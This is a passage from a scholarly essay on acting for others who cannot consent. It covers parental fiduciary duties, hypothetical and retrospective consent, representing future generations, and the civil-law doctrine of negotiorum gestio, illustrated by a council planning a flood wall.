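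Scott and Scott think the parties would choose a rule closer to the one for company directors. Courts presume that a director made a business decision honestly and with reasonable care unless there is evidence of a conflict of interest or gross negligence. The family version, which they call the "parental judgment rule", would leave parents free to decide wherever reasonable parents disagree. Fixed rules would cover only matters nearly everyone agrees on, such as sending children to school and keeping them out of factories.

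They then use the bargain to explain parental rights. Critics had argued that these rights serve parents at children's expense, and often cited the "Baby Jessica" case of 1993. In that case, a mother gave up her daughter for adoption hours after the birth without telling the father. He found out within weeks and went to court. The couple who hoped to adopt the girl kept her until the courts ordered them to hand her over. Experts had warned that the move would be traumatic for her.

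Scott and Scott accept that talk of rights can encourage parents to put themselves first. But they argue that, because parents receive no wages and children cost a great deal, few people would take on the job without some assurance that the law would protect what they put into it. They therefore see authority over the child as something parents are given in advance, in return for care they have undertaken to provide, and can lose if they seriously fail to provide it. Millum, by contrast, holds that parents earn their rights by work they have already done.

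The bargain is imaginary, and the child takes no part in it. The legal scholar Stephen Sugarman objected that most people do not think of parents as agents of the state. Scott and Scott replied that a model should be judged by how well it predicts, and theirs does predict the otherwise puzzling difference in how the law treats parents who live with their children and parents who do not.

### When the family separates

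While a father lives with his daughter, no court tells him how much to spend on her shoes. If he divorces, a court may decide what fixed sum he pays for her support, where she spends her holidays, and which parent chooses her religion, even though he may not have changed at all.

Scott and Scott attribute this to weakened bonds. A father who would have paid for university if he had stayed may refuse once he has left. He sees his daughter less, the visits feel artificial and may involve a quarrel with her mother, and he may have a new family to support. It is no longer safe to presume that he will act in good faith, so explicit orders replace the informal pressures that used to be enough. Parents whose children the state has removed get still more detailed instructions. They may have to stop drinking, attend therapy or leave a violent partner before they get the child back, and a court reviews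 their progress.

The law also tries to preserve the bond that remains after a divorce, through joint custody and frequent visits, because a child cannot replace a parent as a beneficiary can replace a trustee. Scott and Scott cite a study by Maccoby and Mnookin, who found that fathers who saw their children regularly after a divorce were more likely to pay support, although joint custody itself made no difference. This is weak support for the theory, since devoted fathers may be more likely both to visit and to pay.

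### A presumption of affection and a low minimum

The United States Supreme Court relied on a similar presumption in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979). Georgia allowed parents to place their children in state mental hospitals without a formal hearing. The Court held that a hearing was unnecessary if a neutral person, such as a doctor, examined the case and could refuse admission. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "natural bonds of affection" lead parents to act in their children's interests. He thought the existence of some bad parents was a reason for caution but not for giving up the presumption.

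J.R. was in the care of the state, and a public agency had asked the hospital to take him. The Court allowed the agency to use the same admission procedure as a parent. Justice Brennan dissented on this point because he thought a social worker's relationship with a child did not deserve the deference due to a parent's. Brennan seems right, because if we trust parents for their affection, we don't have the same reason to trust an official who may barely know the boy.

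Where the presumption does apply, it is hard to overturn. American courts may end a parent's rights only on clear and convincing evidence that the parent is unfit. In effect, the courts step in when outsiders can prove that a parent has fallen below a minimum standard, and leave everything above it to the parent. Much of the harm falls on children whose parents are close to that minimum. Many stay in foster care because their parents can't care for them well enough to take them home but aren't unfit enough to lose their rights. A New York study that Scott and Scott cite found that in 1989 such children spent an average of 4.6 years in care before anyone could adopt them.

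Monitoring can also fail when a parent is far below the minimum. A social worker was following the case of Joshua DeShaney, a small boy in Wisconsin, when his father beat him so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage.

Brinig, in *Parents, Trusted But Not Trustees or (Foster) Parents as Fiduciaries*, replies to Scott and Scott that their model fits foster parents better than biological or adoptive ones. There is a good case for this, since an agency selects foster parents, sets their terms, visits them and can replace them, much as a court supervises a trustee. Agencies have even moved children between foster homes for fear that a strong attachment there would weaken the children's ties to their biological parents, which gives up bonding to keep control. Scott and Scott themselves say that ordinary parents are irreplaceable to their children, which makes those parents very different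 from the fiduciaries the model started with.

Comparing parents to company directors also has problems. Shareholders can read the accounts, vote the directors out or sell their shares, but a six-year-old can do none of these. A fiduciary must normally put his own interests aside, whereas a mother may take a promotion, have another baby or spend money on a holiday for herself. If the duty of loyalty is loose enough to allow all this, calling her a fiduciary adds little to saying that she must take reasonable care of her child. But Scott and Scott's account of how bonds and monitoring can replace each other does not depend on calling parents fiduciaries.

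### The state as supervisor

In most accounts of agency, the principal supervises the agent. Munro (1999), in *A Principal-Agent Analysis of the Family*, points out that in a family the agent, the parent, supervises the principal, the child. A child cannot choose her mother or dismiss her. Munro treats the joy a child brings her parents as a kind of payment, but the child cannot control how much they take, and an abusive father takes payment in forms he has no right to.

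Munro thinks it is reasonable to leave private bargains alone when both sides have good information and can recover from mistakes. A malnourished infant meets neither condition. Most parents may be loving, but there are so many that the state has to assume some will neglect their children, a few of them seriously and repeatedly. Even loving parents may not know what their child needs. In Munro's example, a poor mother can pay for only one visit to the doctor and does not know whether to use it for her own stomach ache, which may be harmless, or her child's cough, which may be dangerous.

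Munro concludes that the state should make schooling compulsory, provide basic health care free, and give some benefits as food or clothing instead of cash. He notes that even Milton Friedman, who generally wanted to give poor families cash, proposed vouchers for schooling. A voucher makes sense only if some parents might spend the cash on something else. Munro also recognises that a state with unlimited access to family life would be appalling, so he wants officials to follow clear rules, parents to get a fair hearing, and judges to review decisions independently.

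*Transfers to Families with Children as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2000) treats the government as the principal and parents as its agents. The government cannot readily see what parents do, but it can influence them by making family benefits depend on how the child fares. This is the reward b again, and luck weakens it in the same way. The paper therefore proposes also using taxes and subsidies to make goods that help children cheaper for everybody, since the government can see that people buy these goods but not which parents do. Its third proposal, compensating parents whose child has low ability, seems fair but conflicts with the first. Unless the government can distinguish low ability from poor care, every payment for bad luck also weakens the reward for effort.

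State supervision also raises the original problem again, because the six-year-old cannot check a ministry's work either. It works as well as it does largely because other adults see her every week. Teachers, doctors and babysitters act as informal monitors, and laws require professionals who work with children to report suspected abuse to the authorities.

### What long-run evidence can show

Nobody can separate one mother's influence from her son's genes and luck, but researchers who follow many families can partly average these out. Studying adoptive families helps because the parents do not pass on their genes. Sacerdote (2007), in *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment?*, studied more than a thousand Korean children whom an agency had placed with American families. The agency matched infants with approved families largely in the order the families applied, so the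 placements were close to random.

Children placed in small families with highly educated parents completed about 0.75 more years of education than those placed in large families with less educated parents, and were 16 percentage points more likely to finish college. Sacerdote estimated that the environment siblings share explained 14 per cent of the variation in years of education and about a third of the variation in drinking. Who raises a child therefore matters, but most of the variation in education came from other sources. The agency had screened all of these parents, so we can learn little from the study about how much damage a neglectful home would do.

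A trial in Kingston, Jamaica, recruited 127 toddlers with stunted growth from poor neighbourhoods. Beginning in 1987, health workers visited a randomly chosen group of the families every week for two years and showed the mothers how to play and talk with their children in ways that would help them develop. Gertler, Heckman and colleagues (2021) traced about three-quarters of the children at the age of 31. Those whose families had received the visits earned 43 per cent more per hour than the others.

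With fewer than a hundred people left in the sample, the true effect could be much smaller. But even an effect half as large would mean that what adults do with a deprived two-year-old can still matter thirty years later. The two studies offer some support for the law's focus on a minimum, because differences between adequate homes appear to matter moderately, while help for very deprived children can matter a great deal.

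Neither study measured what parents ordinarily do with their time. In *Intergenerational Altruism and Transfers of Time and Money*, Bolt, French and colleagues (2025) used a survey that followed everyone born in Britain in one week of March 1958 until the age of 55. It recorded whether parents read to their children and took them on outings. It also recorded how interested teachers thought each parent was in the child's education, which teachers could see but not prove. When the children were seven, teachers described 39 per cent of mothers and 26 per cent of fathers as very interested.

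Bolt and colleagues combined these measures into a single index of parental investment. One standard deviation on the index is roughly the gap between an average family and one that ranks above five families in six. An increase of that size before the age of seven was associated with a rise of about 0.15 standard deviations in the child's reading, maths and other skills at seven. For the same increase between seven and ten, the rise in skills at eleven was 0.10 standard deviations, and for the same increase between eleven and fifteen, the rise at sixteen was 0.13.

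For men who went to college, one standard deviation more skill at sixteen went with 21 per cent higher wages, so the extra attention in the last of these periods would add a little under 3 per cent to their wages. For men who left school as early as they could, the same difference in skill went with wages only 8 per cent higher. These figures are less reliable than those from a trial, because parents may give more time to a child who is already doing well, or to one who is struggling, and the authors say they cannot fully correct for this. Earlier studies differ on whether this makes parental time look more or less effective than it is.

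Their estimates also help explain why parents do the work. An hour with a child added less to the child's future earnings than the parent could have earned by working, so concern for the child's prospects cannot fully explain why parents spent the time. The authors infer that parents enjoyed it, and that about 59 per cent of the time felt like leisure. They also estimate that parents gave the welfare of two children together a weight of 0.53, compared with 1 for their own. Similar studies have found weights between 0.32 and 0.86. These weights apply to a child's whole life, so they are not quite the same as *a* in the simple model, but they suggest that parents care strongly about their children's welfare, though considerably less than about their own.

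All this evidence concerns the average effect of a practice. It gives a mother good reason to expect that reading to her son will help him, but a court could not use it to determine whether her reading did. It also came late, and many parents of the 1958 children would have died before their children reached 55.

### An agent without the bond

The flood wall's results will come later than a child's, and the river, the climate and where people choose to live will add much more noise. If v were 99 instead of 9, the best reward would be 0.01 per unit. A councillor who voted for the wall would also die before anyone could pay him.

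The councillor may well care about the residents of 2126, as many people care about posterity. But a parent's concern grows through daily contact with a particular child who smiles back, and if Bolt and colleagues are right, much of the reward is the child's company. The councillor will never meet the people he is building for. His rewards are the opening ceremony and the approval of living voters, and he might get just as much of both from a handsome wall in the wrong place.

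Outsiders are more likely to notice a parent's neglect than a mistake by someone building a flood wall for future people. A neglected child often looks neglected, and may cry, miss school or tell an aunt. A teacher who has known hundreds of children may notice within weeks. A wall that is too low shows no such signs, and the people it will fail cannot complain because they have not been born.

The family that lives together is therefore a poor model for the council. By Scott and Scott's reasoning, the law can presume good faith where strong bonds make it likely, but needs explicit duties and closer supervision where the bonds are weak. The councillor is further from the residents of 2126 than a divorced father is from his daughter, and is more like the social worker in *Parham*. Wide discretion is a sensible reward for parents because most of them already care about the child. But if it is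 offered to people without that attachment, it may attract those who like having discretion.

Explicit duties would have to concern things someone can prove now. A court could establish whether the council consulted an engineer, published its estimates and spent the money on concrete. Such evidence would reveal gross neglect, as a school attendance register does. It would not show whether the council had tried hard to get the height right, and in a family that kind of effort depends mostly on affection.

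## Can the agreement of future people be assumed, or obtained later?

A councillor cannot ask the residents of 2126 about the wall, but he may still say that they would agree to it if asked, or that they will be grateful for it after the first flood. The first claim appeals to hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give if asked. The second appeals to retrospective consent, the approval a person gives after the act.

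### What "she would have agreed" can mean

A woman arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. The doctor gives her one and says she would have agreed. He probably means that this particular woman, with her own values, would have said yes. If she belongs to a church that forbids transfusions, he is wrong, even if the transfusion saves her life.

Philosophers who say that citizens would agree to obey the state usually mean that any reasonable person would accept its authority, given what life without law would be like. If an anarchist refuses, they answer that he would agree if he were thinking rationally. Their claim depends on the reasons he has and very little on his character.

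Sometimes a claim that people would agree to something is only a claim that it treats them fairly. An executor who says that all the heirs would have accepted his division of the furniture may mean only that everyone got a fair share, which he could have said without mentioning agreement.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that most appeals to hypothetical agreement were like the executor's. John Rawls had argued that principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (Byskov and Hyams, 2022) quotes his reasoning that if the argument for a solution is that it is fair and sensible, the fact that someone would have chosen it "adds nothing of substance to that argument".

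### Enoch's partial defence

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, finds two complaints about hypothetical consent in the literature. One is that consent is a power, and a power changes nothing until someone uses it. A thirsty man gets no relief from learning that there would have been water if it had rained. The other is that hypothetical consent is redundant. Suppose a transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live and see her children grow up. Then the transfusion seems to be permissible because of those wishes, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

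Enoch answers the charge of redundancy with an analogy from chemistry. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. Solubility may explain what the substance does in the body better than any one structure does, because the other structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved her family, always obeyed doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor does not need to know which. We treat actual consent the same way, since a patient who signs a form rarely has to explain why.

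This reply works best when we ask what a particular person would choose. Enoch thinks it may not help with the anarchist, because asking what he would accept if he were rational already means asking what reasons there are. Dworkin seems to be right when the question is put that way.

The complaint about unused powers depends on why we wanted consent. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion, a woman who is a Christian Scientist and a man who is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but is unsure about the woman. The man would probably like to be rid of his fear. The woman regards her faith as part of who she is, so treating her against it is a kind of assault on her self. Enoch calls this concern nonalienation, meaning that a person's life should fit her deep commitments. What she would have said can matter a great deal to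 nonalienation, even if she never says it.

People also want consent because they want the last word, which Enoch calls sovereignty. In his example, his daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass him the salt. He has no deep commitment to salt, but the decision is his because it is his dinner. Once he has insisted, it makes no difference what he would have decided in other circumstances. Enoch thinks political authority is largely about sovereignty, so hypothetical consent cannot justify it, even if a dictator governs in line with everyone's deepest commitments.

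The council can neither respect the deep commitments of the residents of 2126 nor give them the last word. They have not formed any commitments yet, and the ones they form will depend partly on the town they grow up in. Enoch says that sovereignty matters less once a patient is unconscious, and the council might argue that the same is true of people who do not yet exist. But the doctor cannot wait for the patient to wake up, whereas many decisions about the riverfront can wait for the residents.

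Imagining future people's agreement may still improve a plan, though it doesn't give the planner their permission. Enoch points out that someone can ask "What would Jesus do?" to find out what is right without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Similarly, a councillor who imagines explaining the wall to a resident of 2126 might realise that he has left her the repair bill and forgotten the marsh.

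### Deciding for a patient nobody has met

Hospitals often need someone to decide for a patient who cannot. Under the rule of substituted judgement, the proxy, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have done. A daughter may know that her father hated hospitals and twice refused an operation. This evidence can justify a choice she thinks is bad for him, so the rule helps protect him from treatment that conflicts with his own values (nonalienation).

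A newborn has no such history, so the people deciding for him have to use the best-interests standard and choose what is good for him. English law applies this standard to older children too. Under the Children Act 1989, a court deciding a question about a child's upbringing must treat the child's welfare as paramount, and the Act's list of things to consider starts with the child's own wishes and feelings, in the light of his age and understanding. A baby, unlike a twelve-year-old, can tell the court almost nothing about these.

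Byskov and Hyams use medical proxies to support their account of who may speak for future people. They note that a proxy must ask what the patient would have consented to, but then restate this as what the patient would consider in his best interests. This treats two different rules as one, since the Christian Scientist may accept that a transfusion would be good for her and still refuse it.

For people not yet born, only the best-interests standard is available. A good forecast that 80 per cent of residents in 2126 will want a wall would be useful to the council, but it would not be a substituted judgement about any individual resident. Similarly, a doctor who knows that 99 per cent of patients accept transfusions still does not know what the Christian Scientist wants.

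The council's choice may affect who the residents are, so even the best-interests standard has to be adjusted to mean what would be good for whoever lives there. Residents would fairly clearly benefit from safe drinking water and protection from drowning. It is much less clear whether they would be better off with a wall or with a marsh and a smaller town, since that depends on what they will care about. The standard also doesn't settle who the proxy should be.

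### Who would future people accept?

In ordinary politics, someone who claims to speak for a group needs the group to accept the claim. Future people can't do that, so Byskov and Hyams propose a hypothetical acceptance criterion. A legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future generations' interests in a way we can reasonably expect those generations would approve of if they could.

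They recognise that the criterion is no use in this form, because anyone can claim that future people would approve of them, so they derive two tests for climate policy. The first requires representatives to have a reasonable degree of experience living with the harmful effects of climate change, or with the hazards it is likely to make worse. Politicians can get technical advice from a hydrologist, but they cannot so easily learn from an adviser what it is like to lose a home to a flood.

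The second test is whether a representative cares enough about future people to put their case fairly against the claims of the living. People can fake this motivation to gain status or power, so Byskov and Hyams recommend going by what psychologists know about who is likely to care. They cite Daniel Batson's hypothesis that empathy produces a real desire to help, along with studies in which people felt more empathy for someone whose experience resembled their own. Both tests therefore favor people whom climate change has already hurt. In the town, this would mean choosing someone whose house has flooded rather than the engineer or the mayor.

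One objection is that a representative of future people would favour them at the expense of the living. Byskov and Hyams reply that their criterion selects only these representatives. Others would represent the living, and the two sides would have to compromise. This answers the objection, but somebody still has to decide how many votes each side gets, and future people cannot accept or reject that decision.

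A flood victim might also want quick relief, perhaps paid for with debt that later generations would have to repay. Byskov and Hyams answer that the interests of present and future victims often coincide. For example, reducing inequality now should also help later people cope. That may be true, but it doesn't address cases like the debt, where interests conflict and future people most need a representative. They also rely on victims' empathy for later victims, but two of the studies they cite are about empathy with rape victims, which is weak evidence of empathy for people who do not yet exist. Someone who has been flooded may well feel more for the flooded family next door than for anyone in 2126.

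They deal better with the objection that climate change hurts some countries much more than others, so that a lightly affected country might have to choose its representatives from abroad. They propose separate national and international representatives, and point out that most countries have their own victims. Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands have had deadly floods, and the west coast of the United States has had record wildfires. Within each country they would prefer people with little ability to protect themselves, so someone rich enough to move house would be unsuitable.

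Byskov and Hyams raise a more serious objection in a note. Voters sometimes choose charming liars, and future voters might do the same. They reply that some future people would choose liars and others would choose good representatives, so both kinds might count as legitimate. Our duty to promote future people's interests would then give us a reason to prefer the good ones. But in that case we are choosing on the basis of the duty, because hypothetical acceptance doesn't distinguish honest representatives from liars. Byskov and Hyams take no position on whether their criterion is just a way of requiring fair consideration of people's interests, but their reply suggests that it is.

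The experience test also depends on a forecast. If the wall works and the town prospers, the residents of 2126 may have little in common with today's flood victims. The test is still a sensible way to bring useful knowledge into a planning meeting, but it is hard to be confident that it selects the people future residents would choose.

### Approval from the grown child

With retrospective consent, a real person eventually gives an opinion. Parents often rely on this when they make a child practise the piano and tell her she'll thank them later.

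Matthew Clayton develops a similar thought into a stricter theory. He borrows Rawls's idea of public reason, on which the state must justify its basic laws by reasons that citizens with different religions and philosophies can accept. Like the state, parents use force on someone who did not choose them, and they shape what she will value. Clayton therefore requires an upbringing to be acceptable to the child once she has grown up, whichever reasonable outlook she then holds. Teaching her to read passes this test, but baptising her fails because she may become an atheist. In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013), Clayton concludes that parents act illegitimately if they enrol a child in controversial religious practices. Less strict critics would allow practices that she could easily give up later.

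The requirement concerns what the grown child could accept, whether or not she actually does. If her actual approval were enough, devout parents could justify a religious upbringing simply by raising a child who came to share their faith. Clayton's test is therefore a form of hypothetical consent set in the future, and Dworkin can again ask whether the reasons alone provide the justification. The test would let the council build a wall to keep the water out, since people of almost any outlook can see the point of that, but not a wall with a forty-foot crucifix on top.

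### Why later gladness proves so little

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when later approval is a good guide. She starts with an easy case in which she could work on a paper tonight or go to a film, and she knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works. This seems a good reason to think she should work.

Harman then imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him hear and speak. If his parents refuse it, Stevie will probably become a happy deaf adult with friends, interests and strengths that he owes partly to his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he were someone very different. Stevie will probably be glad of their choice too. But Harman denies that it follows that they should refuse the implant. She thinks it is worse to be deaf, and admits that this is controversial, but her objection to the inference doesn't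 depend on it.

Her explanation is that the parents' later preference can be reasonable without showing what they should have chosen earlier. When Stevie is twenty, they can prefer his deafness because they love the particular deaf man he has become. They can't yet have that reason when he is a baby. Beliefs are different because they are supposed to be true, and the truth about a past event stays the same. If I know that I will have a well-founded belief tomorrow, I have good reason to adopt it today. But what I can reasonably prefer may change as I come to love different people.

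A person may also end up glad whatever the agent does. In another of Harman's cases, a fourteen-year-old girl considers having a baby. Whether she has a baby now or a different one in ten years, she will love the child and be glad of her choice. Asking which choice would make her more glad will not help, as Harman's case of a mother of four shows. The mother is only just managing, and a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. But she would be passionately glad of that child, and only mildly glad to have been prudent if she didn't have it.

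Harman still thinks later gladness is usually good evidence. In the case of the paper, working is the better choice, which is why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. The inference fails when something else explains the gladness, such as a mistake, misleading evidence, love for a particular person, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

### A vaccination and a faith

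Suppose a nurse vaccinates a screaming two-year-old against measles. Few people would object. The British Association of Paediatric Surgeons describes "benevolent compulsion" of toddlers as entirely acceptable if the treatment is in their interests. Suppose too that the child, at twenty, reads about measles and says the nurse was right.

Her approval is good evidence because the injection did not affect her ability to judge injections. People who never had the vaccine can look at the same facts and agree with her, and an unvaccinated man deafened by measles may wish that somebody had held him down and vaccinated him. Harman considers a principle that requires the person to be glad if the agent acts and to regret it if the agent does not. She leaves open whether this principle is always correct, but it is a better test than gladness alone.

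Even so, the child's interests and her parents' permission made the injection permissible at the time, not the young woman's later approval. The nurse would have acted just as well if the girl had died in a car crash at ten, or had grown up to campaign against vaccines. If permissibility depended on the later verdict, nobody could have known on the day whether the nurse was doing wrong.

Suppose parents raise a boy in a strict religion and never tell him that anyone might reasonably doubt it. At twenty he thanks them. His gratitude may be sincere, but it is weak evidence that they were right to raise him this way, because their methods shaped the judgement he uses to assess them. The same methods might have made him equally grateful for another religion.

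These methods do not always succeed. *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights* discusses the philosopher of education Paul Hirst, who came to think that his religious upbringing had wronged him. He recalled that nobody had tried to show him that questioning its doctrines was legitimate or important. We learn more from Hirst's criticism than from the grateful boy's praise because Hirst was raised to approve of his upbringing. For the same reason, we learn more from a person's praise of her upbringing if it taught her how to criticise it.

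Every upbringing affects a child's values, including one that encourages her to question everything, so this influence alone is not reason enough to dismiss her later approval. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts from the view that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious, and discusses adaptive preferences, in which people come to want whatever their circumstances allow. A practical test is whether the act left the person with the information and confidence to disapprove, and whether people with a different upbringing agree with her.

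The council is unlikely to indoctrinate anyone about a wall, but building one could have some of the same effect unintentionally. People who grow up behind a wall may never miss the marsh, though they might have been horrified by a proposal for a wall if they had grown up beside the marsh. Their approval would be weak evidence for the council's choice between the two, because they would have known only one. It would be better evidence that a wall was preferable to a flood, since people in towns that had flooded would probably agree.

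### Being glad to exist

A person who owes her existence to an act has a further reason to endorse it. Harman considers people who argue that abortion is wrong because they are glad their own mothers did not have one. Their gladness is reasonable, but she denies that anyone needed to share it before they became people with thoughts and relationships.

The same problem would affect a survey of the town in 2126, because many residents may owe their existence to the wall. A woman who likes her life and loves her children may be unable to wish that the council had done anything else. But if the council had built the gilded fountain, or had let the river ruin half the town, different residents would have been glad that it did. Almost any policy that leaves people with lives worth living is likely to get this kind of support, and the survey can't include the people who would have existed only under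 another policy.

The residents' answer would be more useful if they put aside whether they are glad to be alive and asked only whether the council used the evidence it had or ignored a cheaper way to protect them. Their verdict could be fair and well informed, but it would come a century too late to authorise anything. A council that acts on its prediction of that verdict is relying on hypothetical consent again.

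### Would they agree to this agent?

Suppose we knew that every resident of 2126 would agree to the wall. The council could build it, but so could a water company, a rich landowner or the engineer from the next town, and the residents would be equally well protected in each case. Their agreement to be protected from flooding therefore doesn't establish who may dig up the riverbank, let alone who may bill the pensioner.

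They might also agree to the wall but object to how it was built. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it from her office while she was away. Similarly, a resident of 2126 might be happy with the wall but angry that a cement company chose the site.

The residents' agreement could also cover who builds the wall. Perhaps they would accept one only from an elected council. Byskov and Hyams rightly ask about the representative as well as the policy. But their tests only narrow the choice to a class of suitable people, which in one town may include several hundred residents whose homes have flooded. To choose among them, Byskov and Hyams would create new public offices with a selection process. Living people would have to set up and run that process, so they would be the ones appointing the representative.

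Agreement to an outcome can seem to settle who may act when only one person is able to. If a child is drowning and only one man is near enough to reach her, she would agree to be rescued, but he is singled out because he is the only one there. If five strong swimmers were on the bank, her agreement would apply equally to any of them.

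## When does the law accept someone who acts for another person unasked?

A storm tears a hole in the roof of an empty house. The owner is trekking abroad and nobody can reach her, so a neighbour pays a roofer 2,000 to mend it before the rain ruins the ceilings. Several neighbours could have done the same. She would probably agree to the repair, but that doesn't determine which of them should arrange it. Under the law that much of continental Europe inherited from Rome, anyone may step in on certain conditions, and the law then settles what he and the owner owe each other. Lawyers call this negotiorum gestio, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate.

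*Negotiorum Gestio in Roman and Modern Civil Law* (Lorenzen, 1928) traces the doctrine to a Roman edict about people who had conducted lawsuits for absent friends. Roman lawyers later extended the edict to other kinds of help. According to the emperor Justinian's textbook, this was useful because people sometimes have to leave home suddenly, and nobody would look after their affairs without some way to recover the costs. *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012) adds that the doctrine grew out of social duties between close associates, or between masters and their clients. The people it first served could therefore expect to meet again.

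### What the neighbour must show and do

Under Roman law, the neighbour could recover his 2,000 only if he had dealt with someone else's business for that person's sake. He didn't have to know whose business it was. If he thought he was acting for Titius but the business belonged to Sempronius, he could claim from Sempronius. If he had acted purely for his own profit, he could claim no more than the owner had gained.

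He also had to act without a mandate from the owner or any other legal duty to her, since separate rules covered guardians and hired agents. He had to expect repayment, too. Lorenzen quotes a jurist's opinion that a man who had supported his sister's daughter out of affection could not later claim the cost from her.

The repair had to be useful from the owner's point of view when the neighbour began it. A man who propped up a building could recover his costs even if it later burned down, provided he had taken proper care. The neighbour's own belief that the work was useful was not enough. If the owner had abandoned the house because repairs cost too much, the neighbour got nothing for repairing it, even if he had made it more valuable. As a rule, the owner also had to be unable to deal with the matter herself and likely to suffer a loss if no one did.

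Under Roman law, an owner who had forbidden a repair did not have to pay for it. If only one of two business partners forbade the work, the person who did it could claim from the other, as long as the partner who had objected lost nothing. The Romans made exceptions for reasonable funeral expenses and for a tenant who repaired the road outside his house when the landlord would not. German law now has a broader exception for duties the owner must perform in the public interest. If an owner's chimney is about to fall into the street, for example, her objection may not count.

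Once the neighbour has started, he also has a duty to finish the job, take care, account for what he has done, and hand over anything he has gained from it. In Roman law, someone who intervened to avert imminent danger, for example by mending a roof in a storm, was liable only for gross negligence. But if he undertook something the owner was not in the habit of doing, such as opening a bakery with the owner's savings, he could be liable even for accidental losses.

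### How four legal systems differ

The owner's will is particularly important in German law. Section 677 of the Civil Code, in LawEuro's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*, requires the neighbour to act as her interests demand in view of her real or presumed will. Under section 678, if he should have realised that she would not want him to intervene, he must pay for the resulting damage even if he did the work carefully. Section 681 requires him to notify her as soon as he can and wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. If the intervention fits both her interests and her will, section 683 lets him recover expenses as if she had instructed him. He must also report to her and hand over what he has obtained. These duties are borrowed from the code's rules for agents who do have instructions, in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs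 of another*.

French law puts more weight on usefulness. In the French Ministry of Justice's English translation, article 1301 of the Civil Code covers a person who "knowingly and usefully manages another's affairs" without the owner's knowledge or opposition. The manager must take reasonable care and continue until the owner or her successor can take over. The owner must honour the commitments he made in her interest, repay his expenses with interest, and compensate him for harm he suffered. If he had a personal interest in the work, article 1301-4 divides the burden between them in proportion to their interests.

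The Dutch code requires the intervener to have reasonable grounds for acting. Article 6:200 gives him compensation if he has properly served the owner's interest, and the usual fee if he acted in the course of his business or profession. Article 6:201 lets him make contracts in the owner's name. Scotland has no civil code, and Jansen describes its rules as basically those of classical Roman law.

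| | Expenses | Harm to the intervener | Pay for his work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if the work fits the owner's interest and will | Yes, including injuries in a rescue | Sometimes, for professionals |
| France | Yes, if the work was useful | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes, if he properly served her interest | Yes | Yes, for professionals |
| Scotland | Yes, if the work was useful | No | No |

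Paying for such work is controversial because it could let people sell services to customers who never ordered them. Jansen reports that European courts became more willing to award professionals payment during the twentieth century, but French and German judges later drew back. They had faced claims from people who had given unwanted medical treatment or tracked down a dead person's heirs without being hired.

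### Why the owner's claims are easier

Suppose the neighbour is a roofer who replaces sound tiles and sends a bill for 5,000. The owner may want damages for his mistakes, an account of what he did, and any profit he made from her property. If she could claim these only when he had a good reason to intervene, she would lose this protection when he had none, which is when she most needs it.

Jansen explains that most European systems therefore treat the two sides differently. The owner can claim against the roofer because he deliberately interfered in her affairs, whatever his motives, but he can claim against her only if his interference was justified. Some German and French writers wanted the same conditions for both sides, which would have made the institution look more like an ordinary contract. Jansen objects that this would leave owners unprotected against unjustified interference. He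 makes a similar criticism of the model rules that a group of European scholars published in 2006.

The current wording of the French code may leave part of this gap open. Article 1301 imposes an agent's duties on someone who manages "usefully", so the owner of the sound tiles might not be able to rely on it. She could still sue under article 1240, which requires anyone whose fault causes harm to repair it, but she would have to prove fault.

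This asymmetry may also apply to the flood wall. A council that rearranges the riverfront for the residents of 2126 could owe them care and an honest account even if it had no warrant to act for them, but it would need a stronger case to charge them for the work.

### Presumed consent or a missing contract

From the eighteenth century, natural-law writers explained negotiorum gestio as a kind of fictitious contract. The neighbour intended to act for the owner, and the law presumed that the owner consented. This explanation is open to the usual doubts about hypothetical consent, but the law reduces them by presuming consent only to things that nearly every owner would want, and by dropping the presumption if the owner turns out to want something else.

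Economists offer another explanation, which is that the law imposes the bargain the owner and her neighbour would have made if she had been in reach of a telephone. Saving the ceilings might be worth 10,000 to her, and the roofer charges 2,000, so a bargain would have left both of them better off. They could not make one because the transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding each other and negotiating, were too high.

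The two explanations can lead to different results. If the owner has often said that she would like the house to fall down, her consent to a repair can't be presumed, however valuable the repair. The economic explanation also takes her wishes into account, but the bargain it imagines must include a price, so it better explains why professionals would be paid. A roofer who would have charged for his time in a real bargain would presumably charge for it in an imaginary one. But Jansen points out that contract law normally requires actual agreement before anyone has to pay for a service.

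Both explanations tend to limit intervention to preventing harm. Suppose the neighbour also installs a skylight. Almost every owner wants a dry house, but many would dislike his choice of skylight, so we cannot presume that this owner consents. The economic case is weak too, because he could have asked her when she came home, and the transaction costs would have been low. The law may impose a bargain about the hole because rain would have come in before she returned. Jansen thinks it obvious that nobody has to tolerate interference that is merely useful.

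The harm limit is more recent than negotiorum gestio itself. Jansen notes that Roman cases mostly involved looking after someone's financial interests, such as managing property or bringing a lawsuit, and that emergency help became the standard example only in the nineteenth century. Many European courts still use negotiorum gestio mainly to divide costs fairly, for example when one person has paid another's debt. The limit is therefore better evidence of what the two justifications can support than of what courts have always done.

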